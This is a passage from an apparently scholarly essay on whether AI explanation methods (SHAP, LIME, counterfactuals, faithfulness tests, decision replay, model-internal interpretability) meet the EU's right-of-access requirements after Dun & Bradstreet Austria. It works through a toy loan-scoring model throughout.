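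Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, ranked SHAP and LIME similarly by expert judgment. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave SHAP 5 and LIME 2 for naming all and only the inputs that matter, and SHAP 4 and LIME 1 for stability. They based these scores on the literature rather than new measurements, and the 5 applies only to exact Shapley values. The 4 for stability seems too high for SHAP with small samples, given the results of Hwang and colleagues.

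Finally, models that make the same predictions can have different explanations. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between such models on 24 datasets and found that the correlation between their SHAP rankings was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of cases. Rankings agreed far more between models of the same type, such as two tree-based models, than between a tree-based model and a linear one. In one example, both kinds of model rated a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor was prior convictions in one and age in the other.

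Thackshanaramana calls this a lottery, but it is less troubling for a legal test than that sounds. With a cut-off of 60, the loan model and the additive card from the previous section make the same decision in all twelve cells. Against a baseline of no missed payments and no address changes, SHAP attributes −15 to each feature for the loan model and −10 to each for the card. The explanations differ because the procedures differ, as they should if the lender must explain the procedure it actually applied. This is a good reason not to explain a decision with a surrogate, however well the surrogate predicts it.

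### The nearest different result

Counterfactuals start from the decision and not from the score. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed looking for the smallest change to a person's data that would produce the desired result. If x is the person's data, x′ the altered data, f the model and y′ the desired output, the search solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The term d(x, x′) measures the distance between the real and the altered data. The squared term measures how far the model's output still is from the target y′, which is 60 for the applicant, and λ sets the weight of this term. When λ is very small, the total is lowest if the data stay unchanged, which leaves the score at 40. The program therefore keeps raising λ and solving again until the output is close enough to the target.

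The loan model allows only whole numbers, so we can try the possible improvements. Changes to both inputs at once would also work, but they are larger than necessary.

| Change | Score | Decision | Distance, counted in events | Distance, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 60 | Approval | 1 | 2.5 |
| One address change instead of two | 55 | Refusal | 1 | 1 |
| No address changes | 60 | Approval | 2 | 2 |

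If every missed payment and every address change counts as one step, the nearest approval is the one with no missed payments. But missed payments may vary less between applicants than address changes, so a developer might divide each distance by the standard deviation of that input. The last column assumes standard deviations of 0.4 for missed payments and 1 for address changes, which makes the approval with no address changes the nearest. Counterfactuals have no baseline, but the lender has a similar choice of distance measure.

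Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell found in their own experiments that rescaling the inputs changed the explanation. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, entrance exam score and earlier grade average, then searched for changes to these inputs that would lead to an average prediction. For a student with an exam score of 36 and a grade average of 3.9, the search using plain distance gave an exam score of 38.2 and a grade average of 1.2. After they rescaled the inputs, it gave 32.3 and 3.8. The explanation for the same student and network therefore shifted from the grade average to the exam score. Their first attempts also produced impossible values, such as −0.65 for a race variable that could only be 0 or 1, until they restricted the search.

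### Which counterfactual to report

Several counterfactuals are usually true at once, so somebody has to choose which to give. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested offering a varied set. Programs such as DiCE now search for such a set, but Sovrano and colleagues gave DiCE only 1 out of 5 for stability. Its search starts at random, so different runs can find different counterfactuals, even though each may be true of the model.

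Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that the right choice of counterfactual depends on what the person wants to do. Someone who wants to succeed next time needs to see changes they can make, while someone who wants to challenge the decision often needs to see the effect of changing a trait they cannot change, such as race, sex or age, because this may reveal that the decision depended on something unlawful. The two sets of changes hardly overlap, so a single counterfactual will seldom serve both purposes.

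Huang and Grote's main example is Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after a personality test. Behm could support a discrimination claim with the counterfactual that a better test result would have got him an interview, although he would still have to show that his condition explained the result and had no bearing on the work. The counterfactual that more work experience would have got him an interview might be equally true and describe a smaller change, but it would not help his claim. Huang and Grote therefore think that a person should be able to rely on any counterfactual that reverses the decision, not just the nearest one.

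Changing only a candidate's race or only their sex might make no difference, while changing both would lead to an interview. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing combinations of changes, and ten doubtful inputs allow 1,023 combinations even if each input has only one alternative value. A computer can check that many quickly, but a readable letter cannot list them all, and a lender that selects a few may select those that suit it. Huang and Grote propose giving people a limited number of queries so that they can test the counterfactuals they care about.

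The lender in the loan model would only need to report the smallest change to each input that reverses the decision, plus any smaller change that the applicant might wrongly expect to be enough. It would therefore report all three rows of the table. The middle row matters because an applicant who reads only that "no address changes" would have led to approval might assume that one fewer change would have helped.

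### When a counterfactual is bad advice

"With no missed payments you would have got the loan" is rather poor advice, though people tend to read it as advice. The applicant cannot undo the missed payment or the moves, and can only wait until the lender stops counting them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recognised that a counterfactual may concern correct data that the person cannot change, and hoped that offering several counterfactuals would solve the problem. Offering several does not help here, because the model has no other inputs.

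An assessor should not fail the explanation for that reason alone. The result criterion is about a past decision, and a fact that nobody can change may well have caused it. The counterfactual can also help the applicant check the data. If one of the two address changes belongs to a namesake, as in the earlier example of a credit bureau mix-up, correcting it would raise the score only to 55 (the middle row of the table). If both do, correcting them would raise the score to 60 and reverse the refusal.

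Inputs that influence one another cause another problem, because the usual search treats them as independent. Changing the input to "no address changes" leaves the missed payment in place and gives a score of 60. But the applicant may have missed the payment because the bill went to an old address. In that case, without the moves there would have been no missed payment, and the score would have been 70. Huang and Grote give the example of income and savings, which a search may change separately even though a higher income would normally raise savings too.

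Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell defended the simpler approach by arguing that errors in a file are often independent and that an accurate causal model would be very hard to build and explain. That defence seems right if the purpose is to describe how the lender's model treated the data, but it is weak if the lender presents the counterfactual as something to act on. SHAP has a related problem. It combines some of the applicant's values with some of the baseline's, so the model may have to score a person who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year-old bank account.

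An applicant can follow the advice and still be refused if the lender has retrained the model. Both successful counterfactuals in the loan model score exactly at the cut-off. If next year's model starts from 69 points instead of 70 and is otherwise the same, the applicant who returns with a clean payment record and two address changes will score 59, and the lender will refuse the loan again. The advice can also fail when the new model is no stricter on average. Thackshanaramana notes that people may need to make different changes when a lender replaces its model with another that classifies them identically.

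The original letter would still be true, because it described the model that made the decision, but the applicant would reasonably feel cheated. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell limited their claim about future results to the "current" model. A lender should do the same in plain words, by giving the date of the decision and saying that the rule may change. It would also help to say that the new score would only just have reached the cut-off.

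### Both methods against paragraph 62

Under paragraph 62 of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Vienna court may accept information on the extent to which a variation in the data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual explanation fits that description almost word for word. The word "extent" is also a reason to give several variations rather than one, since a single change that alters the result tells the applicant little about how the result responds to the data.

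An attribution does not supply this information, and without it a reader cannot get from "−15 for the missed payment" to the score, as the mistaken calculation of 55 showed. The problem is worse when the baseline has the same value as the applicant. If the baseline is someone with two address changes, SHAP assigns 0 to the applicant's address changes, although having none would have reversed the refusal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* credits Edwards and Veale with the broader point that even a correct attribution is inadequate if people cannot use it to challenge the decision or correct an error.

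Counterfactuals have the reverse weakness. Imagine a second lender that has no scores and approves anyone with no missed payments or no address changes. It would also refuse this applicant, and it could truthfully write that having no missed payments or no address changes would have led to approval, but that having one address change instead of two would not. The first lender could send the same letter, even though it adds up points and would refuse somebody with no missed payments and three address changes, whom the second lender would approve. A letter that contains only these counterfactuals therefore doesn't describe either lender's procedure.

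An assessor could therefore accept that a good set of counterfactuals meets much of the result criterion, but should still fail it on the procedure criterion if the lender provides nothing else. An attribution can at best support a description of the procedure, provided the lender states the baseline and mentions any large interaction. This lender does not need an attribution. It could list its three deductions of 10 points, give the score and the cut-off, and add the three counterfactuals in two more sentences. If a model cannot be written out in this way, the lender has to assemble the same elements from its explanation methods and say which parts are approximate.

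### Whether the decision was wrong

Even a complete explanation of the result may not help the applicant show that the lender made a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that popular explanation methods cannot reveal such mistakes, which they define by the lender's own standard. Suppose the lender wants to lend to anyone whose chance of repaying, given the recorded facts, is above 50 per cent. A refusal is then a mistake if the applicant's real chance is above 50 per cent but the model's estimate is below it.

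An explanation can seem to expose such an error when it conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on the German Credit dataset and found an applicant whom it rejected for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted for 1,382. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight, which suggests that asking for more makes repayment more likely. But they had deliberately overfitted the tree, and it was only 68 per cent accurate. Approving everyone would have been more accurate, since 70 per cent of the applicants in the dataset are good risks. The example therefore illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often lenders' models behave this way.

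Freiesleben and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the two requests deserve the same answer, as most people would say. They prove that this implies only that the model makes a wrong decision somewhere near the applicant, which may be the hypothetical approval. In a slightly adapted version of their counterexample, an applicant has a real repayment chance of 20 per cent, the model estimates 40 per cent, and the lender rightly refuses. A very similar person has a real chance of 26 per cent, but the model estimates 52 per cent and the lender wrongly approves. The counterfactual reveals this error, but it doesn't give the first applicant a claim to a loan.

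The result for LIME is weaker still. If a weight points in a direction that cannot be right, and the local line fits closely enough, then some of the model's probability estimates nearby are inaccurate. Every nearby decision could still be correct, because an estimate can be far off and yet fall on the correct side of the cut-off. The paper proves a similar limit for Anchors, a method that finds simple conditions under which a decision almost always stays the same. It mentions Shapley values only briefly and says other explanation methods would probably not change the conclusion, but it does not prove this for SHAP.

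They identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision:

- **Equally good models that disagree.** If the lender trained 100 models in the same way and 40 of them would approve the applicant, a model picked at random from this group has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about that person. This assumes that the recorded facts are correct.
- **Wrong entries.** The applicant proves that a recorded fact is false and that the correct one would have led to approval.
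- **Facts outside the model.** The applicant supplies relevant information that the lender never considered, such as proof of a new permanent job.

Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that lenders should not treat the usual kinds of explanation as an adequate effort to comply with the GDPR, and that people arguably already have a right to these other kinds of evidence. That legal claim does not follow from the mathematics. The Court of Justice required an explanation that lets people contest a decision effectively, not one that proves their case. Huang and Grote usefully distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. The odd result for the loan of 1,382 seems more than enough to start a review, even if the lender could then confirm the refusal.

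Counterfactuals also matter more to their second kind of evidence than the paper's title suggests. To use a wrong entry as evidence, the applicant needs to know what the model would have done with the right one, and Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to query the model to find out. The answer is a counterfactual that the applicant chose. In the loan model, a tenancy record showing that both address changes belong to somebody else proves little until the applicant knows that a = 0 gives 60. Together, the record and the counterfactual show that the lender should have approved the loan under its own rule.

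## Checking that the explanation describes what was actually applied

The Court of Justice of the European Union requires controllers to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied". Computer scientists have a similar requirement, faithfulness, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines as how accurately an explanation represents a model's behaviour for a particular input. The official interpretation of American credit law likewise requires the reasons a lender gives for a refusal to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

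### The model is only part of the procedure

A lender's software looks up the applicant's records, fills in missing entries, calculates a score, compares it with a cut-off and may apply fixed rules that override the result, such as refusing anyone who is bankrupt. The Court's words cover all these steps, because each helps turn personal data into a decision. Tests of faithfulness usually cover only the score calculation. Shanklin and colleagues include the cut-off in their case study but set human intervention aside.

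Suppose a credit bureau does not respond, and the lender's software enters a default of two address changes for an applicant who has never moved. The applicant has one missed payment, so she scores 40 and is refused, when her correct score is 60. An explanation that attributes the refusal to one missed payment and two address changes is faithful to the model, but it omits the default entry that decided the case. CK had a similar problem, because "equal weighting" did not describe the profiling that led to her refusal.

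The law is less strict than the technical idea of faithfulness in one respect. The Court asked for relevant information, so a lender can leave out a step that makes no practical difference, even though the omission would slightly lower a numerical faithfulness score.

### Removing and altering inputs

Most tests of faithfulness change the inputs and measure what happens to the output. Shanklin and colleagues express eight such tests in a common form and sort them into three groups. Some check whether an attribution predicts how far the score will move. Others, of which comprehensiveness is the best known, remove the inputs the explanation names to see whether support for the decision falls. The rest check whether the named inputs are enough by themselves. Sufficiency, for example, keeps those inputs and removes everything else.

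Suppose a letter gives the missed payment as the only reason for the applicant's refusal. Removing the missed payment raises the score from 40 to 60 and reverses the decision, so the letter does well on comprehensiveness. Keeping the missed payment and removing the address changes also raises the score to 60 and reverses the decision, so the letter does badly on sufficiency. The two results are consistent because the refusal depended on the missed payment, but the missed payment alone would not have caused it.

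Attributions have the same difficulty. Explanation infidelity is the average of (predicted change − actual change)² over a set of alterations, so lower is better. Which attribution method has the lower infidelity can depend on what the tester chooses to remove. For this applicant, Shapley's method attributes 15 points to each fact, and the Bayreuth court's method attributes 20. If the tester removes one fact at a time, the applicant's score rises by 20 each time, so the Bayreuth figures are exact and Shapley's are 5 points out. If the tester removes both facts together, the score rises by 30, so Shapley's figures are exact and the Bayreuth figures are 10 points out.

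*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an even weaker version of the test, which checks only that the attributions add up to the right total. A method passes automatically if it guarantees that total.

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a lender must choose two of four reasons for a refusal. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default (a rescaled probability) by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The two tests give these results for three possible notices.

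| Reasons in the notice | Fall when the lender removes both (higher is better) | Shortfall when it keeps only these (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, enquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Credit history, late payments | 7 | 6.5 |
| Credit history, use of credit | 4 | 5.5 |

The second notice scores higher on comprehensiveness, and the first scores higher on sufficiency. Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that would also choose the first, because it ranks reasons by their Shapley values, which split the joint effect into 2 and 2. But the first notice would give the applicant no reason to check the entry on use of credit. If that entry were wrong, correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the reasons listed in the notice.

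Shanklin and colleagues conclude that researchers should not expect to find one correct test, because "faithful" does not specify what is being claimed about the model. Researchers have to choose a test according to how the explanation will be used. For a request under Article 15, this suggests that an assessor should turn each statement in the lender's letter into a prediction and test it. If the lender writes that a clean payment record would have led to approval, the assessor can change that input and run the model. If the lender writes that the missed payment "contributed 15 points", the lender must first state what prediction follows from that figure and which baseline it is measured from.

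These tests also need a replacement for each input they remove. In the loan model, zero works because some people have no missed payments. With real data, the replacement can produce a combination that no applicant has, and *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) warns that such artificial cases can distort the result. For text, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that the usual tests may penalise some methods unfairly, because different methods lead the tester to remove different amounts of information. An assessor should therefore ask what the lender replaced each input with, and whether another reasonable choice gives a similar result.

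### Scrambling the model

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model. The researchers produced a map for a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random ones, and produced the map again. They randomized all the weights at once, progressively through the layers, and one layer at a time. Since the weights contain everything the network has learned, a method that gives the same map before and after randomization cannot be describing what the network learned.

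We can do the same with the loan model by replacing its deductions of 10, 5 and 10 with random numbers, say 3, 12 and 0. The applicant's correct attributions, measured against a clean record, then change from −15 and −15 to −3 and −24. A method that still reported −15 and −15 would be useless as evidence of the lender's procedure, however sensible its output looked.

Some popular methods failed the check. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested passed fully, and the numerical comparisons sometimes detected a difference between maps that looked almost identical. Guided backpropagation, which traces a network's output back to individual pixels, was one of the methods that failed. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check on images containing two objects, only one of which determined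 the label, and guided backpropagation passed. The outcome therefore depends partly on the task the tester picks.

Scrambling is most useful for ruling methods out. A pass shows only that the explanation depends on the model somehow, not that it describes the model correctly. The check also tests the explanation method in general, so it cannot detect a letter that misreports the method's output.

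### Planting a known rule

Researchers can get closer to a right answer by testing whether a method recovers the rule of a model they built to follow a known one. A lender could train a copy of its network on artificial records in which every score follows the loan model. Before testing the method, it would have to confirm that the copy had learned the rule, for instance by running all twelve cells of the score table through it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework* stresses the difference between the pattern in the data and what the model uses. If the copy had learned some other pattern, a method that reported the planted rule would be wrong.

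*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested explanation methods on six kinds of rule planted in six decision models, counting only cases in which the model followed the rule. The methods differed most when any one of several triggers was enough to activate the rule. In the hardest of these set-ups, about 49 per cent of the inputs that LIME ranked highest were real triggers. The figure was 64 to 66 per cent for removing one input at a time, and 97 to 99 per cent for a standard version of SHAP and a variant of it.

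Removing one input at a time fails here because, if either of two facts is enough for a deduction, removing just one changes nothing. The Bayreuth court's rule on similar items was necessary for the same reason. Shapley's method also covers the case where both facts are absent, so it divides the deduction between them.

But SHAP does not do well everywhere. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied it to learned features inside a language model, using 100 pairs of texts that differed by a known edit. SHAP scored 0.52 at identifying the affected features when the edit removed something and 0.79 when it inserted something, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For tabular data, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found that no attribution method was best in all conditions.

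A good result on one planted rule transfers to a real model only if that model contains similar rules, and the lender doesn't know whether it does. Planting several kinds of rules, including interactions and redundant triggers, would help. The tester also has to choose the baseline beforehand, because the correct attribution depends on it even when the rule is known, as in the test models of *XAI-Units* (2025).

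### Replaying the decision

The most direct check is to run the decision again. The lender retrieves the recorded inputs and the model version it used, and compares the new result with the old one. For the applicant, the replay should give a score of 40 and a refusal. If it gives 50, the lender has retrieved the wrong inputs or model, or its records are incomplete. Unlike the other checks, a replay can include the lookups, the cut-off and any overriding rules, so it can cover everything the Court's words cover.

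The loan model always gives the same score for the same inputs, but language models often give different answers because they usually choose their words partly at random. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading systems based on language models, notes that an auditor who reruns a decision and gets a different answer may be unable to tell whether randomness, a new model version or a changed input caused the difference. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that records the runs of AI agents. Its exact replay needs the original weights, software, data and environment, and reliably reproduces the output only if the original run involved no randomness. A later paper on *NovaFabric* (2026) adds that models on another company's servers change over time, so running the same prompt a month later is "a new experiment". A lender that rents a model hosted by another company may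 therefore be unable to show what it applied.

Even a matching result is not conclusive. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) reports three runs in which a language model handled a record with a negative trade price. The model quarantined the record every time, but it escalated the case to a human only in the first run, and it consulted its sources in a different order in the other two. The loan model has a simpler version of the problem, since the additive card would also refuse the applicant. An assessor should therefore compare the scores and the intermediate steps as well as the decisions.

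A successful replay shows what the lender did, and the assessor can compare this with the letter. Checking each counterfactual in the letter takes one more run with a changed input.

### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

These checks matter more because a lender does not always want applicants to find its mistakes. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) centres on the distinction between cooperative and adversarial situations. A developer debugging a model wants the most revealing explanation available, whereas a bank that has refused a loan would rather give one the applicant cannot contest.

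Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations added to a complex model after the fact serve applicants badly in the second situation. Such a model has no single true reason for a decision, only many plausible summaries of what it did, and there is no objective basis for choosing among them. The bank can therefore choose the summary that suits it. On the German Credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, yet SHAP could give quite different explanations of the same prediction for each model. Providers can also deliberately mislead with explanations, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows that even an auditor with full access to the code may not discover which alternatives a provider left out.

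They argue that testing does not solve the problem, because an examiner who can query the model can confirm that an explanation is consistent with it but not that the explanation is the correct one. An examiner with that access would do better to ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly for problems such as discrimination. They conclude that if society is unwilling to give providers so much discretion, it should insist on models that people can read.

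This is a good argument against accepting an attribution just because a recognised method produced it, but a less convincing one against testing explanations at all. A decision may have many true descriptions, but a description can still be false, as when a letter implies a score of 50 and the real score was 40. Explanations are also not redundant for the applicant, who cannot query the model and since 2025 has had a clear right to an explanation. Somebody has to check what the applicant receives. The remaining problem is that the lender can choose which true statements to report. An assessor can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by requiring the lender to state its choices and to report every counterfactual of an agreed kind.

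Some of the same researchers have since formalized the objection mathematically. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could treat other cases more than the person's own result already does. They prove that SHAP values are not informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but are informative if the tree is known to be shallow. Similarly, counterfactuals are informative only if there is a limit on how abruptly the model's output can change.

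In the loan model, for example, an applicant who learns that the baseline score was 70 and that each fact received −15 can infer that a missed payment alone and two address changes alone would lead to the same score. But that score could be 60, 55 or 30, since all of them produce the same attributions. If the lender adds that its rule has no interactions, the score must be 55. If it adds that 10 of the 30 points deducted were for having both facts on file, the score must be 60. Much of what the decision-level part of an explanation means therefore depends on the system-level part.

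### What outsiders can check

An applicant can work through the arithmetic in a letter and notice an obvious contradiction, as CK could. Applicants could learn more by pooling their letters. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how many decisions and explanations such a group would need. It treats an explanation as a simple rule that should hold in a region around one person, which fits LIME but not SHAP. The group can check the rule only if it includes other people in the same region.

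With two inputs, this check is easy, because a few hundred letters might fill the whole score table. With many inputs, the regions become tiny. If a region contains one in a million applicants, 100,000 letters will include on average 0.1 people from it, so most explanations cannot be checked against anyone else's. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users cannot audit explanations of complex models this way, even if a campaigning organisation coordinates them, and see no alternative to an auditor with more access to the model.

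*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a technical reply to Bordt and colleagues that keeps the model secret. The bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each decision it then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the applicant's computer check that the bank ran a stated version of LIME correctly on the committed model. The applicant supplies part of the random number that determines the sample, so the bank cannot keep drawing samples until it likes the result. In the paper's experiments with neural networks and standard LIME, a proof took up to 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to verify.

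This would assure applicants that the explanation is based on the same model used for the decision, which they currently can't confirm. It wouldn't make LIME's description of that model more accurate. For the loan model, the bank could send a flawless proof even though the fitted line puts the applicant at 45.6 instead of 40. The proof also covers only the model and the explanation, so it wouldn't reveal a default value that the lender's software entered before the calculation.

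Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, instead proposes a right to test altered inputs without seeing the model, much like the queries that Huang and Grote suggest. Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Claimants won 101 of the 109 resolved cases in which they had some access to evidence, but only 1 of the 11 in which they had none. These figures are a weak guide to what access would achieve for an ordinary applicant. Stewart warns that they almost certainly reflect which cases reach court. One researcher also coded all the cases, and counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which people with strong cases are more likely to manage.

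For now, the applicant can run only the simplest checks. Scrambling requires access to the weights, planting a rule requires access to the training procedure, and a replay requires access to the logs. The controller has all three but also has an interest in the outcome, so a supervisory authority or a court's expert has to be able to repeat its checks.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

Controllers often object that such access would expose trade secrets or other people's data. Under the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known in the trade, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula may well meet these conditions.

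In paragraphs 67 to 76 of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice accepted that the right to data protection is not absolute and that the right of access should not harm the rights of others, including trade secrets. But weighing these interests must not leave the person with no information at all. Wherever possible, the controller should inform the person in a way that infringes nobody's rights.

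The Court then held that if a controller believes the information contains trade secrets or third parties' personal data, it must give the "allegedly protected" information to the competent supervisory authority or court. The authority or court, rather than the controller, balances the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The Court drew on an earlier judgment about evidence in civil cases, which lets a national court look at personal data itself and then authorise full or partial disclosure to the other side.

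Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access that would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR precludes such a rule because a member state cannot fix in advance the result of a case-by-case balancing. Rijo reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice has likewise rejected a blanket secrecy claim by SCHUFA.

With this procedure, a court could also use the Vienna expert's list of comparable scores without showing CK other people's data. It could recalculate the 25 scores and tell her whether they matched. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority or court must itself verify that the controller's information is accurate. The Court of Justice did not directly answer that question, since its ruling concerns only how much the person may see. But an authority can use its investigative powers to run the checks, and its staff are bound by professional secrecy, which weakens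 the case for withholding anything from them.

The practical difficulty is the authorities' capacity. In *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, A&O Shearman expects further questions about when and how controllers should consult the authority or court, and a heavier burden on the authorities. A small authority may have lawyers who can balance interests but nobody who can replay a neural network's decision.

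If the lender in the loan model claimed that its extra 10-point deduction was a trade secret, it would have to give the authority the whole rule. The authority could check the letter against all twelve cells in a few minutes. It might then require the lender to tell the applicant that the two facts count for more together, but let it withhold the number of points. That would protect little, because an applicant who knows the starting value of 70 and the scores in the three counterfactuals can work out the deduction.

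### A proposed evidence file

An authority can repeat these checks only if the lender kept the right records. The following list is a proposal for what a lender should store with each automated decision. The GDPR does not prescribe such a file, but keeping one would help the lender meet its general duty to demonstrate compliance.

| Item | In the loan model | What an assessor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
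| Model version | The rule in force that day, the cut-off of 60, and any default values or overriding rules | Detect a letter that describes another version |
| Inputs | One missed payment and two address changes, with the source and time of each lookup | Compare them with the letter and the applicant's own documents |
| Score and outcome | 40, refusal, and any intermediate results | Compare them with a replay |
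| Explanation method and settings | The letter as sent; for an attribution, also the baseline, the output it explains, the background sample and the random seed | Recalculate every number in the letter |
| Test results | Replay: 40. Counterfactuals: 60, 55 and 60. Any failed tests | Repeat a selection and look for omissions |

The lender should create the file when it makes the decision. If it waits for a request, by then it may have retrained the model, and the bureau may have corrected the entry. The lender should also keep the explanations it generated but did not send. These are the best available evidence of selective reporting, although nobody can prove that the collection is complete. A lender could use the commitment from *ExpProof* and lodge one for each model version with the authority, which would settle later arguments about which version was in force. The file contains personal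 data, so the lender also needs to set a date for deleting it.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* suggests that an auditor with only records of this kind should be able to reproduce a sampled decision or explain why the replay differs. This standard is demanding, but an authority could apply it to a random sample of files. If 5 per cent of a lender's letters misdescribed the decision, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

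## Where explanations from inside the model fall short

A lender that has its model's weights can study what the model does between the input and the score, as well as replay decisions and alter inputs. Model-internal explanations come from this kind of study, and they look like good candidates for describing the procedure "actually applied".

Suppose the loan model is a small neural network with one hidden unit, h, which switches on (h = 1) when m ≥ 1 and a ≥ 2 and otherwise stays off (h = 0). Its output is

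score = 70 − 10m − 5a − 10h

The scores are the same as before, so the applicant still gets 40. But this time nobody has the rule on paper, so the lender has to work out what h does by examining the network.

### Probes, autoencoders, circuits and graphs

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. A language model has thousands of them at each layer for every token (a word or part of a word), and a single one often responds to several unrelated things, so printing them out would explain about as little as printing the weights.

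A probe tests whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information. The researcher collects activations for inputs with a known property, such as applications from men and from women, and trains a simple classifier to tell the groups apart. If the classifier works on new cases, the activations carry information about the applicant's sex, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe on the loan network could detect whether somebody has moved at least three times, although no step in the rule begins at three.

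A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no such list. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives its two steps as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list, f(x), where each entry is the strength of one learned feature. The function σ typically sets negative values to zero. The decoder adds the features together, weighted by their strengths, to give x̂, a reconstruction of the activations. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b so that x̂ stays close to x while most features stay at zero. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) keeps only the k strongest features for each input. A person or a language model then labels each feature after reading the texts in which it is most active.

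Training an autoencoder to use few features affects what the explanation contains. Suppose a layer has two activations, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has learned three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activations exactly as either 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) or 5 × (0.6, 0.8), but training favours the second, which uses only one feature. If researchers had labelled the three features "late payment", "change of address" and "money trouble", the explanation would mention only money trouble.

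Researchers use circuit analysis to look for the parts of a model that together produce some behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the usual technique, activation patching. Researchers run the model on one input and on a slightly altered input that leads to a different answer. They then copy the activation of a single part from the altered run into the original run and measure how much the output changes. The parts that change it most, with the connections between them, form the circuit.

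In the loan network, we could compare the applicant, who scores 40, with someone who has no missed payments and two address changes and scores 60. The hidden unit is on only for the applicant. Switching it off in the applicant's run raises the score to 50, so the unit accounts for 10 of the 20 points between them. The direct deduction for the missed payment accounts for the other 10.

Attribution graphs combine learned features with circuits. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built them for two of the AI company Anthropic's language models as follows:

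1. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the blocks of neurons that process each token.
2. For a given prompt, they replaced those blocks with the transcoder's features and added error terms to make up any difference from the original model.
3. They kept the model's attention patterns, which control what information it fetches from earlier tokens, exactly as they were in the original run.
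4. They calculated the influence of each feature on later features and on the output, as the strength of the feature times the weight of the connection.
5. They removed the least influential features, grouped similar ones by hand and labelled the groups.
6. They suppressed groups of features in the original model and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

One model, for example, gave the right acronym for a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group". The graph showed separate paths from each of the last three words to features that promote its initial, and from those features to the answer.

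A graph of the loan network would have only five arrows. Three would lead to the score, one each from the missed payment, the address changes and the hidden unit. Each of these would carry −10, because the applicant's missed payment contributes 1 × (−10), the two address changes contribute 2 × (−5), and the hidden unit contributes 1 × (−10). The other two arrows would run from the inputs to the hidden unit. This graph would leave nothing out, whereas graphs for language models leave out a lot.

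### How much of the behaviour they capture

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the transcoder could stand in for the original on prompts where their 18-layer research model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. With 10 million features and no error terms, the replacement chose the same token in 50 per cent of cases. Adding the error terms makes the outputs match exactly, but only because researchers calculate the terms to produce that match. Nobody can interpret these terms, and nothing in the graph explains where they come from.

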